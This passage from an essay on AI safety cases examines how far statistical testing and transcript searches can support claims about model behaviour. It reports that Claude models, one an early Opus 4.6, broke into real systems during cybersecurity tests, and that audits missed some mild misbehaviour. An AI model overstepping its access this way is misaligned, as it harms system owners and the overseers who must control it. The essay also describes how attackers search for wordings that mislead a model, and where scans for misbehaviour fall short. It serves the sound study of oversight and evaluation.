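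METR had raised the same doubt in March in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and inferred that there might be more. It also objected that Anthropic never said how much misaligned behaviour would count against its claim. Without such a limit, a developer can explain away each bad result as it appears. The flood claim avoids this problem because anyone can calculate how many contradictions in a random sample would be too many.

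METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The value of such a record depends on how thoroughly people have looked for incidents. In July, Anthropic announced that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering material for METR. It contained a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a system in January, before METR wrote its March review.

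Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found all four cases again, but no others as serious. Finding known cases is a useful check on a search, as is finding planted failures. But finding four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%, and the people who designed the wider scan already knew what those cases looked like.

### When users search for failures too

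A random sample of past use is weak evidence of how the model will behave when people are trying to make it fail. Suppose contractors write the inspection reports that the flood model reads, and also get paid for repairs. A contractor could try many wordings of the same facts and submit the one that produces the highest risk estimate. If 1 wording in 100,000 misleads the model, a contractor who tries 1,000 at random has about a 1% chance of finding one. A directed search might succeed far more often, so it is a more realistic test of what the contractor could do.

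The claim then has to refer to an attacker's effort, for example "a search of 10,000 model calls finds a misleading wording less than 5% of the time". Each complete search counts as one trial. If the tester runs 59 searches that share no information and all are clean, the claim holds at 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. That takes 590,000 calls, and the result applies only to attackers who search no better than the tester. It also assumes that attackers work alone, because once one finds a wording that works, others can copy it without searching.

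The negation rule would miss this manipulation, because a misled model can still give probabilities that add up to 100%, such as 30% for failure and 70% for survival. A paraphrase rule would catch it, because the model should give the same estimate from two reports of the same facts.

Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. The flood model needs both a safety claim about the ministry's ordinary assessments and a security claim about contractors. A random sample can support the safety claim, and repeated directed searches can support the security claim. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the security claim becomes much harder to defend, because attackers can then use gradients and make as many calls as they can afford.

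### Should the case rest on a failure rate?

Researchers disagree about what testing should contribute to a safety case. Those who work on conservative Bayesian inference want it to produce a number that a decision-maker can compare with an acceptable limit. Barrett and colleagues also find numbers useful for identifying which doubts matter most, but they leave open whether anyone can reach the confidence needed for catastrophic risks.

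Engineers who use falsification tend to treat it as a way to find defects. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained a program to steer other ships into the path of a vessel with automatic collision avoidance. They value this kind of search for the failures it exposes, and state that it gives no formal proof of correctness. But they also write that a system can be deemed safe in validation if a finite search finds no failure. Engineers can reasonably use that rule to decide when to stop testing, but it is a poor basis for calling a ship safe.

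Feakins and colleagues object to any safety case based on the developer's failure to find problems at the end of development. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, with bird-strike tests as only one step among many. They warn that a safety case written after development to justify a decision already made risks becoming mere "paper safety". They want evidence from a system's whole life, including the choice of training data and what happens after release.

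Their objection applies to a safety case that relies on a clean search. The comparison with engines is less convincing for the flood model, because engineers can explain why a blade survives a bird strike, but nobody can yet explain in similar detail how a large model produces a 2% risk estimate for an embankment. Records of how the developer trained the model can raise an assessor's prior confidence, but someone still has to test whether the training worked. *How we measure alignment*, published by OpenAI in December, describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short.

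A developer who claims that contradictions are rare has little excuse for not stating a maximum rate. Cotra complains that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. "Contradictions occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses" is such a claim. If the true rate were exactly at that limit, a random sample of 300,000 uses would contain three contradictions on average. Ten or more would appear in only about one in 900 such samples, so finding that many would be strong evidence against the claim. The developer can first use directed search to find and repair faults, then test the claim on a new random sample.
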